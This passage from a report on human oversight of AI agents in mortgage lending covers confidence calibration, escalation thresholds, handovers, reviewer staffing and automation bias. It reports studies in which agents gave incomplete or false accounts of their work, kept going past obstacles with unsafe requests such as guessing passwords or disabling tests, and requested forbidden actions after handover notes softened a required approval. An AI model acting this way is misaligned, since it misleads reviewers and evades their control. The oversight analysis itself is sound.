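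Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If work marked 90% is right only 70% of the time, software can convert each 90% to 70%. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) used this kind of correction on a system that reads invoices and cut its calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926, because converting the scores does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. To make the same correction, a lender needs staff to check enough files to establish the true success rates.

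Discrimination has also improved less reliably than calibration in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a test of general assistance, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

### Three ways to measure confidence

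The easiest method is to ask the agent how likely it is to be right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) on 100 programming tasks, using the same model to do the work and then assess it. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of its attempts succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so their estimates were almost useless for finding the failures.

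Telling the assessing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. With GPT, it lowered the estimates about as much for successful work as for failed work, which a simple correction could have done. With Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more for failed work, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

Other results for stated confidence are more encouraging. On receipts, *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.845 for the confidence that Claude Sonnet 5 stated. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) found that answers about insurance claims agreed with experts more than 95% of the time when confidence was above 0.85, compared with about 85% when it was between 0.70 and 0.85. Stated confidence is worth testing on a lender's own documents, since a good result on receipts is weak evidence for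 how it would perform on tax returns.

Training can also improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for confidence that matched the outcome of a whole task cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks. The trained agent's confidence was better at identifying the tasks it tended to fail than at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. A mortgage agent with this training might flag self-employed borrowers as difficult but miss its own occasional mistake in reading an ordinary payslip.

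A second method is to run the task several times and see how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the questions were much harder than reading a payslip. But the weakness should persist in newer models, because repetition only reveals errors that vary between runs. It would not reveal that an agent misapplies the overtime rule in the same way every time.

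Asking a different model avoids some of this repetition, but not all of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. Taking a vote can also be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so when the models disagreed, it was better to call a person than to count votes.

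In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on invoices and advertising order forms. They work for OCBC, one of the banks behind SAFR. The table compares their AUROC scores with Kumar's, which also come from invoices.

| Source of confidence | Jin and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.550–0.736 | 0.692 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.544–0.728 | 0.744 |
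| Several signals from the model and the page | 0.908–0.996 | 0.911 |
| The same, plus a second reading | 0.915–0.997 | 0.928 |

Most of the improvement came from checking the page itself. Both systems used signals such as whether the print was sharp and whether conventional text-recognition software read the same characters. Jin and colleagues also compared each page with similar earlier ones to check whether a value was in its usual place. The number of similar pages was the most influential signal in their system, which supports using novelty as a trigger. But each page then joins the collection of earlier pages, so a new layout soon counts as familiar even if the model is reading it wrongly.

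Jin and colleagues' system used a different model for the second reading. Kumar used the same model twice, with one prompt that asked for each field by name and another that asked for whatever values the model found. The model tended to invent values for empty fields with the first prompt and to miss inconspicuous values with the second, so a disagreement between the readings could signal either error. A lender could try Kumar's method before paying for another model.

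Distinguishing correct fields from wrong ones more accurately let much more work skip review. Jin and colleagues set a limit of 10% on errors among the fields the system accepted. Under that limit, the system could accept at most 7% of fields using only stated confidence or repeated runs, but 49% to 72% using all the signals and a second model. With a 5% limit, the fuller method accepted 28% to 68%. Even a 5% error rate would be too high for the income figure in a mortgage file. But the tests were hard, and the models initially got only 52% to 64% of fields right, so a lender with cleaner documents should be able to set a stricter limit.

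### When a review is worth its cost

The confidence level below which staff should review a file depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let *p* be the chance that a file contains a material error, *L* the cost of releasing that error, *c* the cost of a review, and *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches.

Without a review, the expected cost of the file is *p* × *L*. With one, the lender pays *c* and still releases the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

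*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a review costs $60, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and a released error costs $4,000. A review is then worth its cost when the chance of error is above 60 / (0.7 × 4,000), or 2.1%. If the error costs $40,000, perhaps because the lender must buy back a loan and resell it at a loss, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A file with a 1% chance of error should skip review in the first case and go to staff in the second, so using one confidence threshold for all files is a poor idea.

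*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar calculation to content moderation, estimates review costs from the reviewers' time and hourly pay. A lender should add the cost of delaying the borrower. *L* is harder to estimate, because the borrower bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. If the lender counts only its own losses, most refusals will go unreviewed under the formula. If it sends every refusal to staff, it doesn't have to estimate the borrower's loss.

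The formula also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a small model that can hand work to a more capable one. If the cost of the small model's remaining steps is left out, its rule is to hand over when the small model's chance of error exceeds the larger model's by more than the handover cost divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a mortgage reviewer redoes the whole file and gets 2% of files wrong. With *c* at $60 and *L* at $4,000, the lender should escalate only when the agent's chance of error is above 3.5%.

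Low thresholds are hard to use because the lender must know *p* very precisely. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, a lender needs about 140 checked files without a material error to be 95% confident that *p* for similar files is below a 2.1% threshold. For a 0.2% threshold, it needs about 1,400. Until it has them, it can't justify letting similar files skip review.

### Keeping the threshold out of the agent's hands

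A lender could tell the agent the costs and let it choose when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models this way in *Act or Escalate?*, using recorded human decisions, including those on 20,000 loan applications. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked whether it would act or escalate.

The models applied very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Two models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they would tend to escalate even when certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold, so a bank that upgraded to a larger model could see its review queue double or nearly empty.

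Instructions helped, though not enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which means a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. This instruction, combined with more reasoning, raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, close to 100%, but only when the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model generated its own figure, usually too high, and the share fell to about 84%.

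Ordinary software should apply the threshold, as with the agent's other limits. The agent may escalate more often than the software requires, but not less.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a consistent bias in the confidence figure raises costs, and that a larger bias raises them more. Suppose the chance of error in a group of files is 3%, but the agent's confidence implies 1%. If the threshold for review is 2.1%, the files skip review. Reviewing each file would have cost $60 and prevented an expected loss of $84, so the lender's expected loss from skipping review is $24 per file.

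### From Chow's rule to conformal prediction

The idea of declining doubtful cases comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. His 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* set out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters. Chow's rule is to reject when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The formula above adds an imperfect reviewer to this rule.

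Chow's rule depends only on the machine's chance of error. Learning to defer, which researchers developed from about 2018, also accounts for who will receive the case. The system learns from records of human decisions as well as correct answers, and sends people the cases where they are likely to do better than the machine. In the formula, *d* then varies from case to case. A lender's reviewers might be good at assessing irregular income but poor at spotting forged payslips, so sending them more suspected forgeries would achieve little. The lender would do better to send those to a fraud specialist.

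Conformal prediction addresses a different problem, that nobody knows the true value of *p*. In the version Jin and colleagues used, the bank sets a maximum error rate for the work it accepts without review. Software then uses a set of checked cases to find a confidence threshold that meets this limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The model's confidence need not be well calibrated, but if the confidence figures are poor, very little work can skip review.

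The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the checked ones. If a large employer changes its payslip, the old threshold may no longer keep errors within the limit. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so errors could stay below 2% overall while being much more common among self-employed borrowers. A lender can set a separate threshold for each group, but needs enough checked files from each.

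### 500 escalations, 102 errors

Suppose the example lender's triggers send 500 of its 2,000 monthly applications to staff, an escalation rate of 25%. As calculated earlier, 117 of the 2,000 files contain at least one error. Assume 102 of those 117 are among the 500 sent to staff.

The triggers therefore caught 102 of the 117 files with errors, or 87%, and missed 15. Those 102 made up 20% of the 500 escalations, so reviewers also looked at 398 files without errors. Not all of these reviews were needless, since some files were correct refusals that the lender wanted a person to confirm, and others came from borrowers who had asked for a person.

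Reviewers can miss errors in the files that the triggers select. If they catch 70% of these errors, they correct about 71 files and release 31 with errors. The triggers missed another 15, so 46 files with errors go out in total.

The next table shows what might happen if the lender changed the sensitivity of its triggers. The figures for 300 and 800 escalations are also assumed. The last two columns add the cost of reviews, at $60 each, to the cost of the remaining errors. They are calculated as if all 117 files contained a material error, which exaggerates the benefit of reviewing.

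| Files sent to staff | Files with errors among them | Share of error files selected | Share of escalations with an error | Monthly cost if an error costs $4,000 | Monthly cost if an error costs $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 82 | 70% | 27% | $256,400 | $2,402,000 |
| 500 | 102 | 87% | 20% | $212,400 | $1,854,000 |
| 800 | 107 | 91% | 13% | $216,400 | $1,732,000 |
| 2,000 | 117 | 100% | 6% | $260,400 | $1,524,000 |

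If each error costs $4,000, escalating 500 files is the cheapest of the four choices. Going from 300 to 500 finds 20 more files with errors in 200 reviews, a rate of 10%, well above the 2.1% threshold. The next 300 reviews find only five more, a rate of 1.7%, so they cost slightly more than they save. The lender should judge a change by the error rate among the files it adds. The overall rate of 20% is almost ten times the threshold, even though it looks wasteful.

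If each error costs $40,000, reviewing every file costs the least. The 1,500 files that the triggers passed still have a 1% chance of error each, five times the 0.2% threshold. The lender would need much better triggers or a more accurate agent to leave them unreviewed. Even if staff reviewed every file, the lender would release about 35 files with errors. That estimate assumes reviewers still catch 70% of errors when they have four times as many files, which is doubtful if the queue outgrows the staff.

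A file chosen at random has a 5.9% chance of containing an error, so at either cost, a lender without triggers should review all 2,000. Triggers save money by identifying files that are safe to leave unreviewed. A lender that judges triggers only by how many problems they find will overlook these savings.

The escalation rate alone is also a poor measure of success. A HousingWire column on mortgage AI recommends tracking it alongside the cost of buying back loans, which is sensible because a lender can reduce escalations by missing more errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting the share of items sent to review together with the rate of critical errors among those accepted automatically. The error rate is harder to obtain. The lender could identify most of the 398 correct files in the queue from reviewers' records, but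 it would learn about the 15 missed errors only from complaints, losses or checks on unreviewed files.

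## Handing cases over and staffing the review queue

After a trigger flags a case, the reviewer still has to work out what needs deciding. A poor handover can make that take longer than the decision itself. The time each review takes affects how many reviewers the lender needs and how long borrowers wait.

### What the reviewer needs

Suppose the agent again misreads a monthly income of $7,400 as $6,400 and proposes to refuse the loan. A rule-based check flags the case because the figure doesn't match the year-to-date total on the payslip. If the handover said only "income discrepancy, please review", the reviewer would have to search the whole file. The table shows a better handover.

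| Item | What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the monthly income $6,400 or $7,400? At $6,400, the loan exceeds the 43% limit | Template for this trigger |
| Trigger | The June payslip shows $44,400 for six months, which implies $7,400 a month | Rule software |
| Source documents | The payslip, the application form and the bank statements showing salary deposits | Document store |
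| Steps taken | Read the payslip, calculated the ratio, drafted a refusal. Did not check the salary deposits | System log |
| Changes and messages | The file now shows $6,400. The borrower has received a request for another payslip, but no refusal | System log |
| Deadline | 31 July, 30 days after the completed application | Case software |

Most of these items should come from the bank's systems, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done, as one did with the truck lien in Rupawalla's test. A reviewer who relied on that agent's summary would have repeated the mistake. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted work, separates the facts the system recorded from the previous agent's notes.

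Agents describe obstacles much better than they describe their own progress. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs to make and then blocked the work, for example by making the files read-only. The agents could ask for a person's help by submitting a ticket. Of the 3,149 rated tickets, 99.7% fully described the obstacle and all specified the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and checked. Only 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act at once.

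A language model rated the tickets and scored its own highest, although it could not see which model had written each one. Tickets in lending could also leave out steps the agent has already taken. An AI agent handling a mortgage application might explain clearly that a payslip is illegible but omit that it has already asked the borrower for a replacement, so the reviewer would ask again.

Summaries can also weaken a condition without leaving it out. In a mortgage file, "do not pay until the tax office withdraws its claim" might become "tax claim noted, withdrawal expected". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks in which one agent correctly found that an action needed an approval nobody had given, and a second agent received only a handover note. After several rounds of summarising, the note stopped stating the approval as a firm condition in 97.2%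 of cases, and the second agent requested the forbidden action in 31.9%.

Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged notes by adding an explicit stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The stop mattered most, because forbidden actions returned only when the repair left it out, at a rate of 7%. The damaged notes were more dangerous because the second agent was told to treat mere caveats as non-binding. A human reviewer might question a vague caveat, but a lender shouldn't rely on that happening.

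The reviewer also needs the original wording of any request a person has made. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends passing on the full conversation so that customers don't have to start again, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends quoting the original task verbatim. The guide also has the agent propose a next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion. In a lending file, this suggestion belongs at the end, because a reviewer who reads it first may simply agree with it.

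Passing on information doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at handovers in products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce. All three pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but none is documented as checking what the recipient understood. A lender could check by asking a few reviewers to decide cases from the handover alone and then again from the full file. If the two sets of decisions often differ, the handover leaves out something important.

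### Who receives the case

The lender should send each case to someone with the skill and authority to resolve it. A processor can establish which payslip figure is right. A refusal needs confirmation from an underwriter who has the authority to change the decision on a loan of that size. A suspected forgery should go to a fraud specialist, and a message from a recently widowed borrower should go to someone trained in such conversations.

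If a case raises more than one question, such as an unclear income and a suspicious bank statement, two people may need to look at it, but one of them should own the case and make sure both questions get an answer. When the owner's shift ends, someone else has to take over the case. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, requires the next person to accept the handover before the software reassigns the tasks.

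A message to a group may reach many people without any of them having to act on it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes such a case at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers that sent orders to the market. That server still had obsolete code called Power Peg. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

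When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending orders without keeping count of how many had already gone through. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits or stop trading when Knight exceeded them. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

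Knight's software was not an AI agent and acted far faster than a mortgage process, but a lender could also easily dismiss a message such as "payslip format not recognised" as unimportant. An urgent alert should go to a named person on duty, who must acknowledge it, and then to a second person if the first doesn't respond. At least one of them needs the authority to stop the agent. If a single change in payslips sends hundreds of files to reviewers, the person with that authority should also receive one alert about the change itself.

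### While the case waits

Once a case is in the queue, software should block the disputed action and let the agent continue only with steps that don't depend on the reviewer's decision. While a reviewer checks a borrower's income, for example, the agent could request the insurance certificate, but it should not order an appraisal that the lender may not need.

The block is necessary because agents don't reliably stop when they get stuck. When Chen and colleagues' agents met an obstacle that only a person could remove, they almost always gathered enough evidence to recognise it. Without a tool to ask for help, they then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until they reached the step limit. A few agents made unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, always after they had enough evidence to stop. When agents had a tool and instructions for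 escalating, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

Easy escalation has a smaller drawback. In ten runs, an agent handed over a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared. If a credit bureau's service times out, a mortgage agent should try again before calling a person.

The lender also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In CHAP, an agent can ask a person a short question with fixed options, a time limit and a default answer. This would suit questions such as which of two phone numbers to use. A proposed refusal has no safe default, so if nobody answers, it should move to another reviewer and then to a manager as the legal deadline approaches.

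Reviewers should generally take the case with the nearest deadline first, whether the deadline is set by law, the closing date or the expiry of an interest rate offer. But new urgent cases can keep pushing others back, so the lender should also set a maximum wait. The lender should tell the borrower that a person is checking the application and when to expect an answer.

The file may change before the reviewer opens it. If the borrower uploads a clearer payslip, the software can rerun the income rule and close the escalation if the figures now agree. It should not close the escalation if the borrower has asked for a person. For cases that stay in the queue, the handover should show what has changed since the agent wrote it, so that the reviewer doesn't decide on old facts.

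### Four reviewers for 500 cases

The example lender's triggers send an assumed 500 of its 2,000 monthly applications to staff. If a review takes 45 minutes on average, the queue needs 375 hours of work a month. The average would be 45 minutes if each of 200 refusals takes the half hour assumed earlier and each of the other 300 cases takes 55 minutes.

If each reviewer has 120 productive hours a month after leave, meetings and training, and the lender plans to fill 80% of them, that gives 96 hours per person. Dividing 375 hours by 96 gives 3.9, so the lender needs four reviewers.

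Now suppose a large payroll company redesigns its payslips, and escalations rise to 800 a month, which take 600 hours to review. Even if all four reviewers spent every productive hour on cases, they would have only 480 hours, enough for 640 cases. The backlog would grow by 160 cases every month.

After three months, 480 cases would be waiting. With reviewers clearing 640 cases a month in order of arrival, a new case would wait about three-quarters of a month. After four months the wait would be a full month, too long for an American lender with 30 days to notify an applicant. To handle 800 cases a month with reviewers busy 80% of the time, the lender would need seven reviewers, and the backlog could easily become serious before three more underwriters were trained.

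### Why waits grow before the queue is full

Reviewers need spare time because cases don't arrive evenly and unused hours can't be saved for busy days. Planning for 80% use leaves almost a full-time reviewer's worth of hours unfilled. Suppose 20 extra cases arrive one morning and need 15 hours of work. With 500 cases a month, the four reviewers have about five spare hours a day between them and clear the extra work in three days. At 95% use, they have a little over one spare hour a day and need 13 days.

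The next table shows the estimated average wait before a review starts, calculated with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. The estimates assume that cases arrive at random, review times vary widely and any of the four reviewers can take any case.

| Cases a month | Share of productive time used | Average wait, in productive hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 0.5 |
| 576 | 90% | 1.5 |
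| 608 | 95% | 3.3 |
| 627 | 98% | 9 |
| 640 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the number of cases from 500 to 576 adds 15% to the work but triples the wait, and going from 608 to 627 adds only 3% but nearly triples it. A nine-hour wait is more than a day and a half of work, because a reviewer has fewer than six productive hours in a day. These are averages, and some borrowers would wait much longer. Errors with a shared cause also make cases arrive in bursts, so real waits are longer than the formula predicts.

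Splitting the queue by skill lengthens waits too. With 500 cases a month and all four reviewers sharing one queue, the average wait is about 29 minutes. If each reviewer took only one type of case, with the work divided equally, the average wait would be about 2 hours 40 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while another had cases waiting. A small lender should therefore train most reviewers to handle most cases and reserve specialists for the few that need them.

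### What managers do when the queue grows

One quick way to shrink the queue without new staff is to raise the chance of error at which a file goes to a reviewer. That would bring the 800 cases back towards 500, but many of the files that then skipped review would be the ones with the new payslip, which the agent has the least experience of reading. Even in normal conditions, cutting escalations from 500 to 300 loses more through errors than it saves in reviews, on the earlier cost assumptions.

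The second is to shorten reviews. To finish 800 cases in 480 hours, reviewers would have 36 minutes for each if they spent all their time on cases, or 29 minutes if they spent 80% of it. Reviewers who had been comparing a payslip with the bank statements might then check only the payslip. The manager would see the shorter waits immediately but might not learn about the missed errors for months.

Dealing with the cause would be better. Suppose the new payslip layout is the only reason for the 300 extra escalations. One reviewer could take those files as a batch and check only the income, perhaps in 15 minutes each. That would take 75 hours instead of 225 and bring the total to 450 hours. Four reviewers could manage that for a month or two, though with longer waits. Meanwhile, technical staff could correct how the agent reads the new layout. If reviewers found no material error in about 140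 of these files, the lender could justify no longer escalating files because of the layout, under the 2.1% threshold worked out earlier.

Some surges have no such simple cause, so the lender should train staff from other teams in advance and decide when to call on them. It can also slow the agent's intake, so borrowers wait at the start of the process rather than right before closing.

### When people took over at Alibaba

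Good staffing doesn't help much if cases reach people too late. The Chinese company Alibaba tested how well staff take over from an agent on its shopping site Taobao, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

From 15 to 31 August 2024, Alibaba gave the agent to 302 randomly chosen customer service workers, while 345 others continued without it. The study covers 680,676 of their chats, including those from the two weeks before. The agent could handle only standardised questions, which made up 5.8% of chats. A worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. Monitoring software could also hand the chat to the worker if the request was beyond the agent (a technical escalation) or the customer seemed frustrated or distrustful (an emotional escalation).

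Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%. Customer ratings and repeat contacts (a customer returning with the same problem within seven days) did not change significantly. However, chats suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The chats that people still handled alone became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often, which may explain the improvement.

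Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start. The table gives the difference between the two sets.

| How the agent's chat continued | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
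| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

The duration figures are coefficients from a logarithmic model, and these approximate percentage changes only when they are small. The exact conversions are about 50% more time for emotional escalations and about 48% less for chats without an escalation.

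Workers could repair technical failures with extra time, but they had much less success with frustrated customers. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, while technical ones and unprompted takeovers came earlier. After an emotional escalation, workers asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative, although they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers make less effort when a chat seems beyond saving. The difference in the number of messages was modest, at 8.9 after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one.

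The evidence for early intervention is weaker than the evidence for the agent's overall effects, because nobody randomised the escalations. Wang and colleagues matched chats by how they began, including the mood of the customer's first message. But the emotional group contains only customers who later became frustrated, and some would have become frustrated with a person too. Workers also chose which chats to take over, so they may have picked ones they could still rescue.

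A lender has good reason to transfer a dispute at the borrower's first objection. If a borrower says the agent has her income wrong and the agent defends its figure three times, the reviewer has to deal with her anger as well as the income question. The lender should also watch for dissatisfaction in cases that never reach staff. On Taobao, customers whose chats were not escalated gave much lower ratings, though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

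The effects will probably differ in size at a bank. The average Taobao chat lasted less than eight minutes, and the workers were remote freelancers who followed scripts and were paid per chat. A mortgage reviewer usually takes over a file with no customer waiting for a reply, so an hour's delay may do no harm. But a wrong decision matters far more than a clumsy conversation, and a borrower may give a high rating to a pleasant reviewer who approves a loan the borrower can't afford. The Taobao agent was also a 2024 system that needed a person in 65% of its chats.

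Wang and colleagues also discuss whether dedicated staff should handle supervision. Specialists might step in sooner, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and could lose touch with ordinary work. Workers who also handle their own cases stay in practice but may be slower to notice trouble. A lender with four reviewers has another reason to mix the roles, because cases would wait longer if the queue were divided.

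### What oversight costs

Reviewers can cost much more than the AI they supervise. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, the source of the figure Pan cited, puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs and use of the language model at only 20% to 25%. These percentages exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the people who maintain the agent. On these figures, halving the price of the model would cut variable costs by 10% to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by 35% to 37.5%.

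At the assumed $60 each, the example lender's 500 reviews cost $30,000 a month, or $15 per application. If oversight made up the same share of its variable costs as in McKinsey's example, everything else would cost roughly $10,000 to $13,000. The rise to 800 escalations because of one new payslip would add $18,000 in reviews. Even if the model were free to use, the savings would not cover that increase, so a business case that assumes a steady escalation rate could fail.

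McKinsey's figures for opening bank accounts are more optimistic. It expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs, and estimates that the full cost per customer could fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. Two to four teams of people still oversee the process. These savings are a poor basis for a mortgage lender's budget, because the example is illustrative, McKinsey earns money by advising companies on such projects, and a mortgage raises harder questions than a new account.

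McKinsey recommends redesigning the work to produce fewer exceptions and simpler reviews. For instance, getting payroll data directly from employers would prevent many payslip queries. Redesigning the work is different from sending fewer doubtful cases to staff, although both reduce the cost of oversight.

The lender needs to record the trigger, waiting time, review time and any change to the outcome for every escalation, so that it can find where a redesign would help. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends monitoring how often people override agents and how quickly they respond. If one step escalates a high share of its cases, the policy may be unclear or a tool may be missing. Pan writes in The Business Times that banks need to know which reviews catch serious problems and which only add delay, but accepts that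 a bank may keep a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything there.

The budget should include the cost of errors as well as reviews. At $4,000 per error, the earlier assumptions imply that the lender loses about $182,000 a month to errors that the triggers or reviewers miss, about six times the $30,000 it spends on reviews. A manager responsible only for review spending has an incentive to cut it, so the same manager should be responsible for both amounts.

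## Making sure reviewers catch errors

Under the earlier assumptions, the example lender's reviewers see 102 faulty files a month among their 500 cases, catch 70% of them and approve the other 31. A faulty file that a person has approved can be harder to correct than one nobody has reviewed, because colleagues and auditors have less reason to reopen it. Even so, 74% of the 86 deployed systems in a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

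### Why reviewers approve wrong files

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by confirming a refusal because the agent recorded an income of $6,400, without reading the payslip. If the reviewer checks the income carefully but overlooks a missing car loan because the agent flagged only the income, that is an error of omission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A bank has some control over all three.

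People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

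This matters if the lender is considering reviewing everything. Only 5.9% of its 2,000 files contain an error, compared with 20% of the 500 that the triggers select. If reviewers of all 2,000 missed errors as often as the students did, 60 of the 117 faulty files would get through, compared with 46 if they reviewed only the selected files. The 60 is only an illustration, because reading a mortgage file is very different from looking at cells, but it shows how reviewing more files can let more errors through.

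Time pressure has a similar effect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking with a formula from search theory. If finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*). For reviewers who catch 70% of errors in the assumed 45 minutes, *κ* is about 37 minutes. If a surge in cases cut reviews to 29 minutes, they would catch only 54%, and 47 of the 102 faulty files would pass instead of 31. The formula oversimplifies by treating the whole review as searching, but it gives a manager a rough idea of how many more errors faster reviews would miss.

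Reviewers who trust the agent too much also choose to check less. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people, by having it check drafts of company briefs against the original filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. A bank could easily mislead its staff in the same way by telling them that the agent gets 99.5% of steps right. That figure is true at the example lender, but reviewers need to know that one in five files in their queue has something wrong with it.

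A well-written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the fluent explanations accompanying a language model's output increase its credibility. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In a loan review, a link to the payslip line that shows the borrower's income should therefore help the reviewer catch errors, whereas a paragraph on why the borrower's debts are excessive may make errors harder to catch.

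AI reviewers may react differently. Another paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, unrelated to the one on cheques, analysed 4,551 judgments by language models checking compliance work. Long accounts of the procedure made some models reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. Banks therefore shouldn't assume that tests on AI reviewers predict how their staff will behave.

Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and approve the file anyway. This is likely when disagreeing requires a manager's signature and agreeing doesn't, or when the bank judges reviewers by how many files they close.

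### Overseers of discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the few large experiments on oversight that included bank staff. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran the experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to lend to or hire. The applicants were people who had earlier done sums for money or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

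About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants were just as likely to follow it as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who saw the fair AI's recommendations did not, and those who saw the generic AI's discriminated against women.

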